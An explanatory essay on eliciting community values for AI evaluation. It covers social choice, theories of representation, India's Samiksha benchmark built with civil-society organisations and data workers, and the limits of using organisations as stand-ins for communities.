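# Finding out what communities want from AI systems: organisations as stand-ins, opinion surveys and deliberation

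## What it takes to ask a community about an AI system

AI developers and evaluators sometimes want to know what a particular community expects of a system so they can train or grade it accordingly. A community is a group of people who share a place, language, identity or situation that shapes what they need from the system. Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state their values, preferences or needs in a usable form. Developers can consult organisations that work with the community, survey a whole country, survey the people the system affects, or bring community members together to discuss the questions before giving their judgments.

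Most chatbots are already trained using people's stated preferences, usually those of hired raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training large language models, people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model to those choices and train the chatbot to score well on it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers had until then found their raters on platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and that the training merged any disagreement among them in an opaque way. Constitutional AI, an alternative method, trains the model on a written list of principles, but somebody still has to decide who writes the list.

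### An illustration

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, posted in January 2026, a month before the summit, describes a woman in India who writes to a chatbot in a mix of Hindi and English. She says that her husband sometimes hits her and that she does not want to send him to jail, and asks whether she can do anything to stay safe. The chatbot replies in English that this sounds like domestic violence and that under a 2005 law she can complain to a Protection Officer or apply to a magistrate.

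The Project, which works to involve the public in evaluating and governing AI, judges the reply technically correct and expects it would pass most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It still considers the reply a failure because the chatbot ignored her dilemma and her language. The post offers two alternative replies in her own mix of languages. One, modelled on what a helpline counsellor in New Delhi might say, gives her a confidential 24-hour number. The other draws on legal organisations in South India and explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her, which is different from jailing him.

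This is an illustration, not data on how often chatbots answer this way. In the post, no woman in that position tells the Project that she would prefer either replacement. The replacements also differ, since one puts a conversation first and the other a court order. The woman herself, women who have left such marriages, the counsellor, a lawyer or the Indian electorate could each say which is better, but they would probably disagree.

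### Five steps and the choice in each

Finding out what a community wants from an AI system by asking it requires defining the population, choosing who speaks for it, asking a question, combining the answers, and turning the result into a way to score a model. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls three of these choices standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find them out) and aggregation (how to merge them). He argues that designers must make these choices at the start rather than leave them to the process, which needs an initial set of voters and rules. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

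The first step is to decide who has standing, meaning whose views count. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. They may like to go fast, while everyone else, who suffers the environmental harm, has no say. In the Indian case, the population might be women whose husbands hit them, everyone who writes to the chatbot in Hindi, or all Indian adults. The husbands are affected too, so a designer has to decide whether to include them.

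Few projects can ask everybody, so the second choice is how to pick the speakers. Conitzer and colleagues list several ways: draw a subset that resembles the whole population, let the population elect representatives, or let each person delegate their say to someone else. Practical limits also affect who is included. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, an experiment in training a model on principles from the American public, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) matched 1,002 adults to the population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match by race, because the recruiting firm's tools did not allow it, and they screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI. An evaluator can also ask a stand-in, or proxy, to answer in place of the people concerned. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the Indian project Samiksha,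 which gets its input from paid data workers and from civil-society organisations, bodies outside government that work with or on behalf of a group.

The next choice is the format of the question. Conitzer and colleagues want input that is natural to give, informative about what people want, and usable for training, but a format can meet two of these aims and fail the third. An open comment box is natural and informative, but at the time of their paper developers had no good way to train on the comments. Asking people to put answers in alphabetical order would be natural and usable, but would reveal nothing about what they want. The way the question is presented also matters. Huang and colleagues asked participants to vote on short statements and add their own, and found in pilots that without example statements people were confused and proposed things outside the scope. They wrote 21 examples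 and acknowledge that choosing them was subjective.

The fourth choice is aggregation, the rule that turns many answers into one result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three candidate replies to the woman.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

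The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three counting rules. Under the Borda count, an option earns two points for each first place and one for each second. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six. Four of C's voters move to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11. The ranked-pairs rule compares two options at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The rule discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B wins.

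A better formula will not remove the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a rule lets one person dictate the result if it turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options only by how people rank those two. Any usable rule must therefore give up at least one of these conditions. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes adding up individual views from searching for principles that everyone can accept, which relies more on discussion than on calculation.

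Last, somebody turns the result into a rubric, the written criteria that human raters or an LLM judge (a language model used in their place) apply when scoring a model's answers. That person decides which criteria count and what score is good enough. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reality Check* that benchmarks rarely define adequate performance for a given setting. The original reply to the woman would pass a rubric that checks only legal accuracy but fail one that also requires an answer in her language. Much can be lost at this step, even after careful consultation. Huang and colleagues trained their model on the public's principles but acknowledged that they had no direct measure of how closely it followed them.

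None of these choices is neutral, which is why Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views only moves the moral decisions elsewhere, often where outsiders cannot see them. That seems right, though it is a better reason to publish the choices than to avoid asking communities.

### What people can tell an evaluator

People asked about an AI system may report values, preferences or needs, and studies do not always distinguish between them. A value is a lasting principle or priority. A preference is a choice among options. A need is something a person is worse off without, whether or not she asks for it. The woman in the illustration states a preference (no jail) and a need (safety), but she does not state the values behind the preference. She may believe the marriage is worth saving, or she may have no income of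 her own, in which case her preference could change as soon as her situation did. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, raise this as an objection to judging projects by preferences alone. They would rather have the affected community define what is good by naming what its members have reason to want to do and be.

The format of the question largely determines whether an evaluator learns about people's values, preferences or needs. Asking whether family disputes belong in court elicits values, while asking people to choose the better of two replies elicits momentary preferences. According to Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, people say they want an accurate and honest AI, but when they rate actual answers they tend to favour the one that agrees with them. Needs are the hardest to identify. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished what people want from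 what is good for them whether or not they want it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, her field still has no agreed account of the latter that researchers could measure. Many political scientists therefore study expressed preferences instead, and AI evaluators are tempted to do the same.

The public, the stakeholders and the community also need to be distinguished. The public is everyone in a country or other jurisdiction, whether or not the system affects them. A stakeholder is a person or body that uses the system, runs it or is affected by it. For the chatbot in the illustration, the public is everyone in India. The stakeholders include the woman, her husband, the company that runs the chatbot and the helpline that would take her call. The community is women in her situation. A survey of the public would mostly collect the views of people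 who will never send such a message. A meeting of stakeholders might treat the company's claims as equivalent to the woman's. Schwartz and colleagues cite a stakeholder process from the Alan Turing Institute that begins by identifying the groups the system is most likely to harm.

### Four ways to represent someone, and a statistical one

When an evaluator reports that a group was "represented", the word can mean several things. Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still the usual starting point, and four of her senses matter most here.

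- Authorisation is the represented people's act of giving someone the right to speak for them, as voters do in an election.
- Accountability is their power to question, correct or remove whoever speaks for them.
- Resemblance, which Pitkin calls descriptive representation, holds when the speaker is like the people represented or has shared their experiences.
- Acting in someone's interest, her substantive representation, concerns what the speaker does for them and whether it serves them.

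She also describes a symbolic sense, which depends on whether the represented accept the speaker as standing for them.

Someone can easily represent a group in one sense but not in another. Suppose that the counsellor in New Delhi has taken calls from battered women for ten years, and that an evaluator asks her which reply is best. She may serve those women's interests better than anyone else the evaluator could find. But she lacks authorisation, because no caller chose her to speak to an AI company, and she lacks accountability, because no caller can remove her if she gets it wrong or is even likely to hear of it. Whether she resembles the callers depends on her own life, but even having once been in their position would not give her their permission. Pitkin thought that resemblance left no room for accountability.

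The evaluator may treat her as the women's representative anyway. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, calls this audience conferral. A listener gives someone the standing of a group's spokesperson by relying on her word, sometimes without her knowledge. This gives her influence but does not authorise her to speak for the group.

In statistics, a representative sample is a set of respondents chosen or weighted so that its make-up matches that of a defined population. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the idea to Anders Kiaer, who proposed it to the International Statistical Institute in 1895 and described such a sample as an approximate miniature of the population. In 1934, Jerzy Neyman shifted the emphasis from the sample to the method of drawing it. In modern probability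 sampling, people can have different chances of selection, as long as the researchers know those chances and can weight the answers to correct for them. No sample can match its population on every characteristic, so someone has to decide which characteristics matter.

The statistical sense is closest to Pitkin's resemblance and has the same gaps. Survey respondents have no mandate from anyone, and a sample that matches the country well does not ensure that a small community within it is heard. If one Indian adult in a hundred were in the woman's position, a perfect sample of 1,000 would include about ten such people, and their answers would barely move the average.

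### Two reasons to ask, and a dispute about one of them

An evaluator may consult people to learn what works for them or to make the resulting decision legitimate, and these purposes call for different designs. For learning what works, a few well-informed people may be enough, and the test is whether the system then serves people better. For legitimacy, those who live with the decision must have had a fair say in it, even if an expert would have reached the same answer alone. Consulting the counsellor is an excellent way to learn what works but does little to make the decision legitimate.

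Baum sees a tension between asking a community to get better answers and asking it for the sake of legitimacy. The claim that a crowd gives better answers is circular unless the standard for "better" comes from outside the crowd. But people who ask for the sake of legitimacy do so to avoid imposing a standard of their own.

Legitimacy, as a reason for consulting a community, is central to a long-running dispute over whether alignment, the fitting of AI systems to human values, should be decided democratically. Seth Baum argued in his 2020 paper that fairness is a limited reason for consulting society, because designers who do so still build in ethical choices of their own. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, 2025) contrasts democratic approaches, in which the people affected decide what norms an AI must follow, with epistocratic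 ones, in which experts on norms decide. It quotes defenders of the democratic side who fear that a closed process will favour particular groups or amount to imposing values on people. The democratic argument is that reasonable people disagree deeply about right and wrong, so no expert can simply prove that a given norm is correct, and giving everyone a fair say justifies the norm instead.

Steingrüber and Baum test two versions of the case, one of which is about results. People often know best what is good for them, and Condorcet's jury theorem seems to strengthen this argument. It shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the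 time, the majority is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. But real voters influence one another, experts could also vote among themselves, and the theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer, which the democratic side had declined to assume.

The other version holds that an AI assistant coerces its user when it subjects him to somebody else's norms, for example by refusing to buy him meat. Steingrüber and Baum reply that this is coercion only if he has no easy alternative, such as using another assistant or going to the shop himself. A government could therefore reduce coercion by keeping differently aligned systems available, without putting anybody's norms to a vote. Steingrüber and Baum add that a democratic procedure needs rules, which some of those affected may reject, and that whatever everybody can agree on may be too little to guide a system. They favour combining expert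 judgement with public input, at least for some uses. The point about alternatives also applies to the woman in the illustration, for whom a poor reply matters far more if the chatbot is the only service she can reach unobserved.

Kazeev and Phan go further and reject aggregated preferences as a target. They propose a fixed minimum standard under which every system should aim at competence, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Local values may shape what goes beyond that standard. They think negotiation among the parties would not solve the problem, because people whose values violate the standard would bring those values to the negotiation. Their strongest evidence is that raters reward flattery in the moment. This counts more against that way of eliciting preferences than against elicitation in general, since they also report that people say they want accuracy when asked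 directly.

The floor also can't be used to choose between the two replacement replies. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by whether the system solves the user's actual problem, and they judge success by the user's goal. The original reply fails that test if the woman's goal is to be safe without a prosecution. The counsellor's number and the protection order could both pass, so somebody would have to find out which of them women in her position need first.

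## How the Samiksha project in India uses organisations as stand-ins

The Collective Intelligence Project told the story of the woman and her chatbot to explain Samiksha, which tests language models on questions that Indians might ask in everyday life. The name is a Sanskrit word for careful analysis. The Project devised the approach. Its partners are Microsoft Research India, which guided the method, and Karya, which offers paid digital work to people in low-income communities and which recruited the workers and collected the data. The three organisations first ran a pilot on health questions, from June to August 2025. Hamna and colleagues published it at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction, and received an Honorable Mention.

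The partners needed a practical way to hear from local people. *Jhilmil*, the Collective Intelligence Project's web page announcing the pilot, argues that civil-society organisations are often best placed to supply local context and knowledge of the subject, and that they have strong incentives to join the debate about AI. Hamna and colleagues add that these organisations have little time. Community members are the best judges of whether a tool helps them, but they rarely get the chance to evaluate one. The partners therefore asked the organisations for general guidance and paid individuals to do the detailed work.

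### Five organisations and their representatives

The researchers shortlisted Indian health organisations that work closely with local communities. Most of these organisations already had some experience with chatbots. The researchers emailed a description of the research, and five organisations agreed to take part. Each chose one of its own members to speak for it. The researchers did not pay them.

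The pilot paper's acknowledgments list ARMMAN, Eka Care, iLab, KHPT and KhushiBaby. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* gives KHPT's full name, the Karnataka Health Promotion Trust, and mentions a separate project on adolescent health that Karya and KHPT began that year. The pilot paper's references list Eka Care as a co-publisher of a medical exam benchmark in Indian languages. Elsewhere the paper refers to the five organisations only by number, so readers cannot tell which organisation held which view. It describes them all as civil-society organisations and does not specify which are charities and which, if any, are businesses. A charity that visits pregnant women and a firm that sells health software might both give good advice about chatbots, but they would know different people and have different interests.

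Four of the five organisations had already deployed a chatbot. This was useful because they had seen what people type, and two of them shared real messages with their users' consent. One explained that its chatbot had not become popular because health workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web. But an organisation that runs a chatbot is a stakeholder itself as well as a stand-in for others, and its view of the community may be skewed towards people who already use such tools. An organisation that had considered chatbots and decided against them was also less likely to make this shortlist.

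Two researchers held each interview, mostly in English, with some Hindi or Malayalam. One asked questions while the other took notes, and they made no recording. The researchers had planned to ask the organisations for sample questions with ideal answers, but soon switched to open conversation. The representatives were willing to help but could manage only a few hour-long sessions over the whole project, which left no time for writing test items or scoring answers. Instead, the representatives talked about their users, the questions people bring, and what they would praise or fault in a chatbot's reply.

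Hamna and colleagues say they continued until further interviews stopped producing new themes, which is called theoretical saturation. This is a modest claim with five speakers. There are no recordings, so nobody else can check the researchers' summary against what the representatives said.

### From 15 themes to 810 questions

The researchers drew 15 themes from the notes and condensed them into eight: access to primary healthcare, injuries and infectious disease, chronic conditions, wellness habits, reproductive health, maternal health, children's health and senior care. They put everything else under a ninth heading. They then wrote example questions for each theme. In one, a woman wants to change gynaecologist without awkwardness because her current one tells her mother everything.

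Karya recruited 15 workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and asked them to write questions they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They could skip any theme. Coordinators sent back questions that were too general or sounded like a textbook. Each worker wrote about 50 questions for 10 rupees each, making 270 per language and 810 in all.

Many of the questions are about family life. A Malayalam speaker who had a caesarean six years ago says that everybody is now telling her to have another child, and she hopes for a normal delivery this time. A Hindi speaker says that the older women at home want babies breastfed straight after birth but the hospital doctors prevent it, and asks what the family should do. A Kannada speaker has diabetes and doesn't feel like taking the tablets. These questions are the best argument for the method, because an exam-based benchmark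 would contain few like them.

The examples also influenced the workers' questions. An example about a snakebite led to several questions about rat bites, and one about avoiding mango and jackfruit in pregnancy may have prompted a question about papaya leaves. Hamna and colleagues also found that the workers' questions leaned towards general information rather than urgent problems. The questions were spread evenly across themes by design, so the spread does not reflect how often people ask about each theme.

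Workers translated 260 real users' messages from a deployed chatbot's logs into each of the three languages, but the researchers left all of them out of the scoring. Many, such as "Tell me about implants," came from the middle of longer conversations and made little sense alone. Some mentioned medicines or government schemes that do not apply in every region. Excluding such messages is fair in a test with one question and one answer, but it means that every question the models were scored on came from a worker doing a paid task.

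### The workers as stand-ins for users

In Samiksha, organisations stand in for communities, and data workers stand in for the people who will use the chatbots.

The 15 workers who wrote the questions, eleven women and four men, were between 19 and 36 years old. Ten had an undergraduate education, four had a graduate education and one had finished high school. All of them regularly used AI chatbots at work and in their own lives. Hamna and colleagues describe them as representative end users. That is plausible for young, educated Indians who already use chatbots, but less so for the low-income and rural groups that the organisations work with, whose realities the paper says its design puts at the centre.

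The writers' ages also matter, because one of the eight themes is senior care and nobody over 36 wrote a question. One Hindi speaker asks how to manage meals in a household of all ages when the elderly need separate arrangements. That is a real problem for the cook, but an evaluator who wanted to know what an old woman needs from a chatbot would have to ask her, or at least someone closer to her age.

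The paper doesn't include the workers' incomes or whether they live in villages, so some may well come from the communities in question. Karya says its workforce passed 100,000 in May 2025, a month before the pilot began, so it may have been possible to recruit a more varied group. The partners have at least become more careful in their wording. The page for *PARIKSHA*, an earlier evaluation of Indian-language models by Microsoft researchers, claimed that its workers "represent the average Indian".

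### How the workers rated the models

The pilot tested Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam. The researchers told each model to act as a health expert, reply in the worker's language and keep to a word limit. They didn't write ideal answers for comparison, because good ones would have taken a lot of expert time and many of the questions had no single right answer.

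Twenty-three native speakers rated the replies, 12 of whom had also written questions. They judged each reply on four criteria, answering yes, somewhat or no, and recorded a voice note to explain each choice:

- clarity and fluency
- helpfulness and relevance
- accuracy, as a matter of general perception
- completeness and conciseness

They also compared pairs of replies and chose the better one in each. The coordinators told them to follow their own preference and did not define a good answer.

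Qwen3 came first on the average ratings, with Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. The pairwise comparisons put Qwen3 first as well, by a clear margin in Hindi and Kannada and a slight one in Malayalam. (The researchers also tried language models as judges, which agreed about last place but not always about first.)

The workers found accuracy hard to judge, even though they only had to say whether the information seemed trustworthy and correct. Their score therefore measures whether an answer sounds right to a layperson. The score is useful because people act on advice that sounds right, but it doesn't measure whether the advice is safe. Hamna and colleagues conclude that experts need a separate rubric for accuracy and safety.

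### What happened to the organisations' advice

The organisations gave fairly specific advice about what makes a good reply. The researchers condensed it into the four criteria, leaving out a good deal. They say they did this with single-turn conversations and non-expert raters in mind.

| What the organisations asked for | Where it appears in the pilot's criteria |
|---|---|
| Begin by asking for missing details | Nowhere |
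| Use relatable, accessible language | Clarity and fluency |
| Inform people without overwhelming them | Completeness and conciseness |
| Reassure without prescribing | Nowhere |
| Consider the user's family and social situation | Nowhere by name; perhaps part of relevance |
| Avoid a premature diagnosis | Nowhere |
| Send people to nearby care when appropriate | Nowhere by name; perhaps part of helpfulness |

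The first row shows the most serious loss. The organisations said that a reply should start by asking for missing details, because people often leave them out of a first message, as the chatbot logs also showed. But the researchers excluded the log messages for lacking context, and the coordinators told the workers to put enough context into the questions they wrote. The test therefore left out much of the difficulty the organisations had warned about. A model that replied with a sensible question might even have lost marks, since the rubric covered whether the answer directly addressed the question.

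The question about the gynaecologist shows why the family row matters. A reply could explain in perfect Hindi how to find another doctor and not mention the mother, who is the woman's actual problem. A rater might mark it down for relevance, but the criteria don't require her to. The pairwise comparisons partly make up for this, because a worker who disliked a cold or tactless reply could choose the other one, but they still record the worker's taste rather than the organisations' advice.

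The organisations also disagreed. One favoured a reassuring reply that might be slightly optimistic, such as telling the user that medication will help while directing her to a nearby clinic. Another wanted factually complete answers with references. The organisations with chatbots had noticed a similar split among users. Community health workers liked short replies, while patients and their carers preferred longer, more comforting ones.

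This looks like a disagreement about what a health chatbot is for, and the answer may depend on who is using it. Hamna and colleagues responded with a broad rubric that treats completeness and conciseness as one criterion and does not score reassurance, so neither organisation's view prevailed. They could instead have written two rubrics, one for health workers and one for patients, and reported both.

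The representatives said repeatedly that their observations came from their own experience and could not replace input from actual users. The researchers took this as support for bringing in the data workers, which is only partly reasonable. The representatives were presumably thinking of the patients and health workers they serve, who are a different group from 15 chatbot users in their twenties and thirties.

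### The larger study

The partners then expanded the project, and their figures for its size vary. In January 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project reported more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and six domains, with over 100,000 human evaluations. Karya reported over 20,000 queries in four domains. The fullest account, *Samiksha* by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, reports 23,785 queries about health, law, finance and education, and about 150,000 human assessments. The queries are in Indian English and ten other languages, including Hindi and Assamese. *Samiksha* also reports interviews with 14 organisations, though its breakdown by domain adds up to 13.

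Much of the procedure stayed the same. Each organisation named its own representative, and the researchers took notes without recording. In the pilot paper, the researchers had promised to work out a way of paying organisations as their involvement grew, but the partners did not pay them this time either. Seven of the 14 organisations had deployed chatbots, and two more were building one.

The rubric changed more. For content and for language, raters now ticked any faults they found, such as missing details or a bad choice of words. An answer scored 3 with no faults, 2 with one and 1 with two or more. Because the pilot's workers had struggled to judge accuracy, raters now said instead whether they would trust the answer completely, only after checking it, or not without an expert. They also rated how well the answer reflected their local context, which restored some of what the organisations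 had wanted. The overall score was the average of these four ratings. Raters who could not judge local context, because nobody in their area would ask such a question, entered −1. Taken literally, the printed formula includes that code in the average, so an answer with full marks on everything else would score 2.

The models differed most on the local-context question. Some, for example, answered Bengali questions as if the user lived in Bangladesh and recommended payment services from there. The mistake is understandable, because the researchers had not specified where the user was. It also shows that a shared language does not by itself make people one community for this purpose, since Bengali speakers in India and Bangladesh need different answers.

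The raters gave Qwen3-235B-Instruct the highest average of the 14 models they assessed, 2.68 out of 3. OpenAI's GPT-5 came last, a quarter of a point lower. When workers compared answers in pairs, however, Google's Gemma-3-27B came first and GPT-5 came second. Developers have since replaced several of these models, so the rankings are mostly of historical interest. The reversal still matters to anyone designing such a study, because native speakers judged the answers both times, and only the question format and the particular answers differed. Bhat and colleagues found GPT-5's answers wordy, full of jargon and poorly adapted to India. A rater working from a list of faults would notice these problems, but someone comparing two answers side by side might still prefer the one that included more information.

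The two formats also give different impressions of how good the models are. The average score across all 14 was 2.57 out of 3, but in the pairwise comparisons the workers said that both answers were bad 23.8 per cent of the time and that both were good only 0.6 per cent of the time. Health had the worst results in both formats.

The larger study still tested one question and one answer at a time, and the people who checked the questions required them to include relevant details. Bhat and colleagues say that the model should have asked where the user was when answering a question about the services at a village health centre. Raters could not reward a model for asking this under the rubric, but they could tick a box saying that the answer did not fully address the question.

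The legal questions show how much a worker's question can differ from a user's. One worker, a Malayalam speaker, asked what legal protection and support are available to a woman who faces abuse from her husband or his family. The woman in the Collective Intelligence Project's illustration raised the same subject, but the worker's question is in the third person, in one language, and already about the law. Within law, the models scored lowest on family and marriage, and they might have done even worse on messages like the one in the illustration.

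### Expert validation and the partners' claims

According to the Collective Intelligence Project's January post, the partners took a representative sample of the workers' evaluations back to experts and civil-society groups, who confirmed that the workers understood the criteria consistently and that their ratings agreed with expert judgement. If so, this would address the main worry about using lay raters.

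Bhat and colleagues describe a more limited exercise. They held online workshops on health, education and finance, but not law, with 11 experts from six organisations. The experts rated a small set of selected answers, mostly in English, and then discussed them. The stated aims were to build trust, understand the experts' views, discuss the answers and refine the criteria. The researchers do not report how often the experts and the workers agreed. The Collective Intelligence Project may have had other evidence in mind, but what the researchers have published does not substantiate the claim of agreement.

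The workshops were more valuable for the criticism they produced. The health experts wanted firm prohibitions, including a ban on advice about doses. They also objected to chatbots suggesting yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because a frightened patient may take the easier option and delay treatment. A participant from Nagaland, in the north-east, said that the models kept recommending courses in digital technology, although young people there generally hoped to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work. The finance experts complained that the advice depended on access to a bank, when most people in the communities they serve rely on informal lenders and savings.

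All three groups asked for chatbots that find out more about the user before answering. The health organisations had asked for the same thing in the pilot, and neither rubric measured whether chatbots did this. The organisations were therefore consistent enough as informants, but they had no power to make the researchers act on what they said.

People from the three partners wrote both papers, and the partners have an interest in the method's success. Karya sells evaluations and lists Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, among the organisations that trust it. The larger study also included a model from Microsoft, one of the partners. None of this shows that anyone biased the results, and GPT-5's low scores suggest that the raters did not favour OpenAI. Reviewers at CHI assessed the pilot, but peer review does not test whether an outside team would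 get the same results with its own organisations and workers.

Repeating Samiksha elsewhere would help, and the Collective Intelligence Project says that Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka have shown interest. Sri Lanka has already run a small version, which the organisation says found major gaps in how models perform in smaller countries. Its post doesn't include who took part, what they asked or how large the gaps were.

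When Anthropic opened its office in Bengaluru, it announced that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on evaluations of locally relevant tasks in fields such as agriculture and law. Experts from Indian non-profits, including Digital Green and Adalat AI, are contributing. Anthropic said the work would guide improvements to future models and that it intended to publish the evaluations.

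The arrangement gives the organisations more direct access to a developer than the pilot did, but it also ties them more closely to that developer. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was supporting Adalat AI's new national WhatsApp helpline, which uses Claude to give people updates on their court cases and to translate and summarise legal documents. Adalat AI will therefore see where Claude fails people trying to follow a case, which makes it a well-informed judge, but it also depends on the company whose model it is helping to evaluate. Anthropic could reduce this problem by adding legal organisations that do not use its products, and by publishing what each organisation asked for alongside the final rubric.

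## When an organisation can speak for a community

The Samiksha partners interviewed organisations first and then paid other people to write questions and rate answers. An evaluator with less money might stop after the interviews and treat the organisations' answers as the community's own. That step relies on an argument with four premises:

- The organisation knows what members of the community want or need.
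- Its own interests do not pull it away from theirs on the question at hand.
- It reports what they want, rather than what it thinks they should want.
- The evaluator could not do as well by asking the members directly.

If community members can be asked easily and safely, the evaluator should ask them directly, even when an organisation knows the community well, shares its interests and reports its views faithfully. Even an excellent stand-in adds a step at which someone can make a mistake. These qualities are also only reasons to trust that the organisation's answers are right, and do not give it a mandate to speak for anyone.

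### Where the argument can fail

An organisation learns about a community through contact with its members, and it usually has more contact with some than with others. A helpline counsellor, for example, hears only from women who know the number, have a phone and can find a moment alone. Some of the women who never call may be the most likely to try a chatbot instead. In its guidance on assessing how digital products affect people's rights, the Danish Institute for Human Rights suggests asking whether an organisation has regular contact with enough people, and with enough different kinds of people. The institute would not treat an LGBTI organisation as representative if almost all its members were young gay men. It also recommends speaking to several organisations where they exist, since one disability group may concentrate on physical access and another on mental health.

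An organisation can also know a community well without knowing what an AI system does to it. The Eticas Foundation audits algorithms together with the people they affect. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum write in *Community-led AI Audits* that even experienced organisers and advocates often know little about the technology, which makes it harder for them to describe or challenge the harm it causes. The problem is probably worse for a hidden system, such as one that ranks job applicants, than for a chatbot whose replies anybody can read.

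Defenders of stand-ins can answer that an individual often knows only her own case. A woman deciding whether to ask a court for protection has probably never done so, while a counsellor may have heard from hundreds of women who did and may know what went wrong. For some questions, that experience is more useful than another opinion from someone facing the choice for the first time.

The premise that an organisation shares its community's interests can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. An organisation needs funds and a reputation, and its staff tend to recommend the kind of help they know. The helpline number and the court order in the Collective Intelligence Project's illustration may both be good advice, but each closely fits the services of the organisations behind it. Defenders would say that interests only have to match on the question at hand, and that an evaluator can consult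 different kinds of organisations. Consulting several helps when their biases differ, but not if they all assume that a woman in trouble ought to contact a formal service.

Faithful reporting is difficult because it is easy to confuse what someone would want with what would be best for her. The Danish Institute for Human Rights warns that relatives may see harm in a digital product that the person concerned is delighted to have. Similarly, a counsellor might know that most of her callers do not want to involve the police, but think they are mistaken and recommend a reply that urges them to go to the police. Sometimes an evaluator wants this kind of professional judgement. For example, when the health experts in Samiksha's workshops asked for a ban on advice about doses, their request did not have to reflect patients' wishes. But the evaluator should then record the answer as expert advice,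 not as the community's view.

Defenders are on their firmest ground when they say that asking people directly may be impossible or dangerous. The Danish Institute for Human Rights gives several such cases:

- Interviews could expose people to violence or reprisals, as in a war zone or under a repressive government.
- Stigma makes people unwilling to talk, especially about a characteristic that others cannot see.
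- The community no longer trusts the company that is asking.
- The product is at such an early stage that nobody can yet identify the people it will affect.

Money and time can also be obstacles. For the woman in the illustration, safety is the obvious concern, since a researcher's phone call could alert her husband. Organisations can also reach people outsiders cannot. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues note that vulnerable communities are often closed to strangers, so an auditor may need an organisation's connections to find participants.

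These are good reasons to work through an organisation, but most of them don't justify letting it answer for its members. A helpline could pass an anonymous questionnaire to women who have left violent marriages and agreed to hear from researchers. These women are not in the same position as women still living with violence, but they are closer to it than most counsellors are. The Institute presents proxies as a supplement to limited direct contact, or as an alternative where contact is impossible or too risky. Even when a carer speaks for someone who cannot fully explain her own experience, the Institute advises asking whether that person can take part with support.

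### How AI projects have used stand-ins

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) found that using stand-ins was a common tactic in the projects it examined. The researchers collected 80 papers that reported involving stakeholders in designing an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. For each paper, they recorded why the project involved people, what those people could influence, who took part and how.

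The participants had little power in most projects. The project leads chose them in 74 of the 80, and only six projects used established relationships with community groups to help select participants. In 68 projects, the researchers asked people for preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those asked only once. Eight projects let participants help shape the system's purpose. None let them decide against using AI, partly because every paper Delgado and colleagues collected described the design of an AI system.

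Some projects used stand-ins who resembled the affected group or worked with it. Educators stood in for children in the design of a robot, and actors trained to play patients helped with a health counselling bot. One interviewee in industry turned to colleagues with backgrounds similar to those of the intended users, but admitted that technology company employees are unusual in other ways. Delgado and colleagues warn of "mistaken identity", in which designers assume that someone who resembles the group, or knows it, shares its preferences. Members of a community disagree with one another, and those who are easiest to recruit are seldom the most marginalised.

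Other projects put user-experience specialists between the affected people and the engineers. The specialists chose the participants, explained the technology to them and reported their views to the engineers. One interviewee on the technical side had hardly spoken to the participants. This arrangement risks biased intermediation, in which the specialists unintentionally amplify some voices and lose others.

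The remaining tactic replaces the person with a model. In one project that allocated resources with the help of volunteers, participants made a series of choices, and the researchers trained models on them to decide in the participants' place, because nobody could vote a hundred times a day. Many participants changed their priorities during the process. Someone who first wanted resources close to home might begin to consider poverty rates elsewhere. Because a model trained on such choices reflects what a person thought at the time, its votes can go out of date. Delgado and colleagues call this risk stale modelling. Researchers can now also prompt a language model to answer as if it belonged to a group, without first asking any member of that group.

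An organisation consulted about a chatbot can run all three risks: it may differ from its clients, pass on only some of their views, and rely on old knowledge. A counsellor who learned most of what she knows before her callers had smartphones could be wrong about what they would type to a chatbot.

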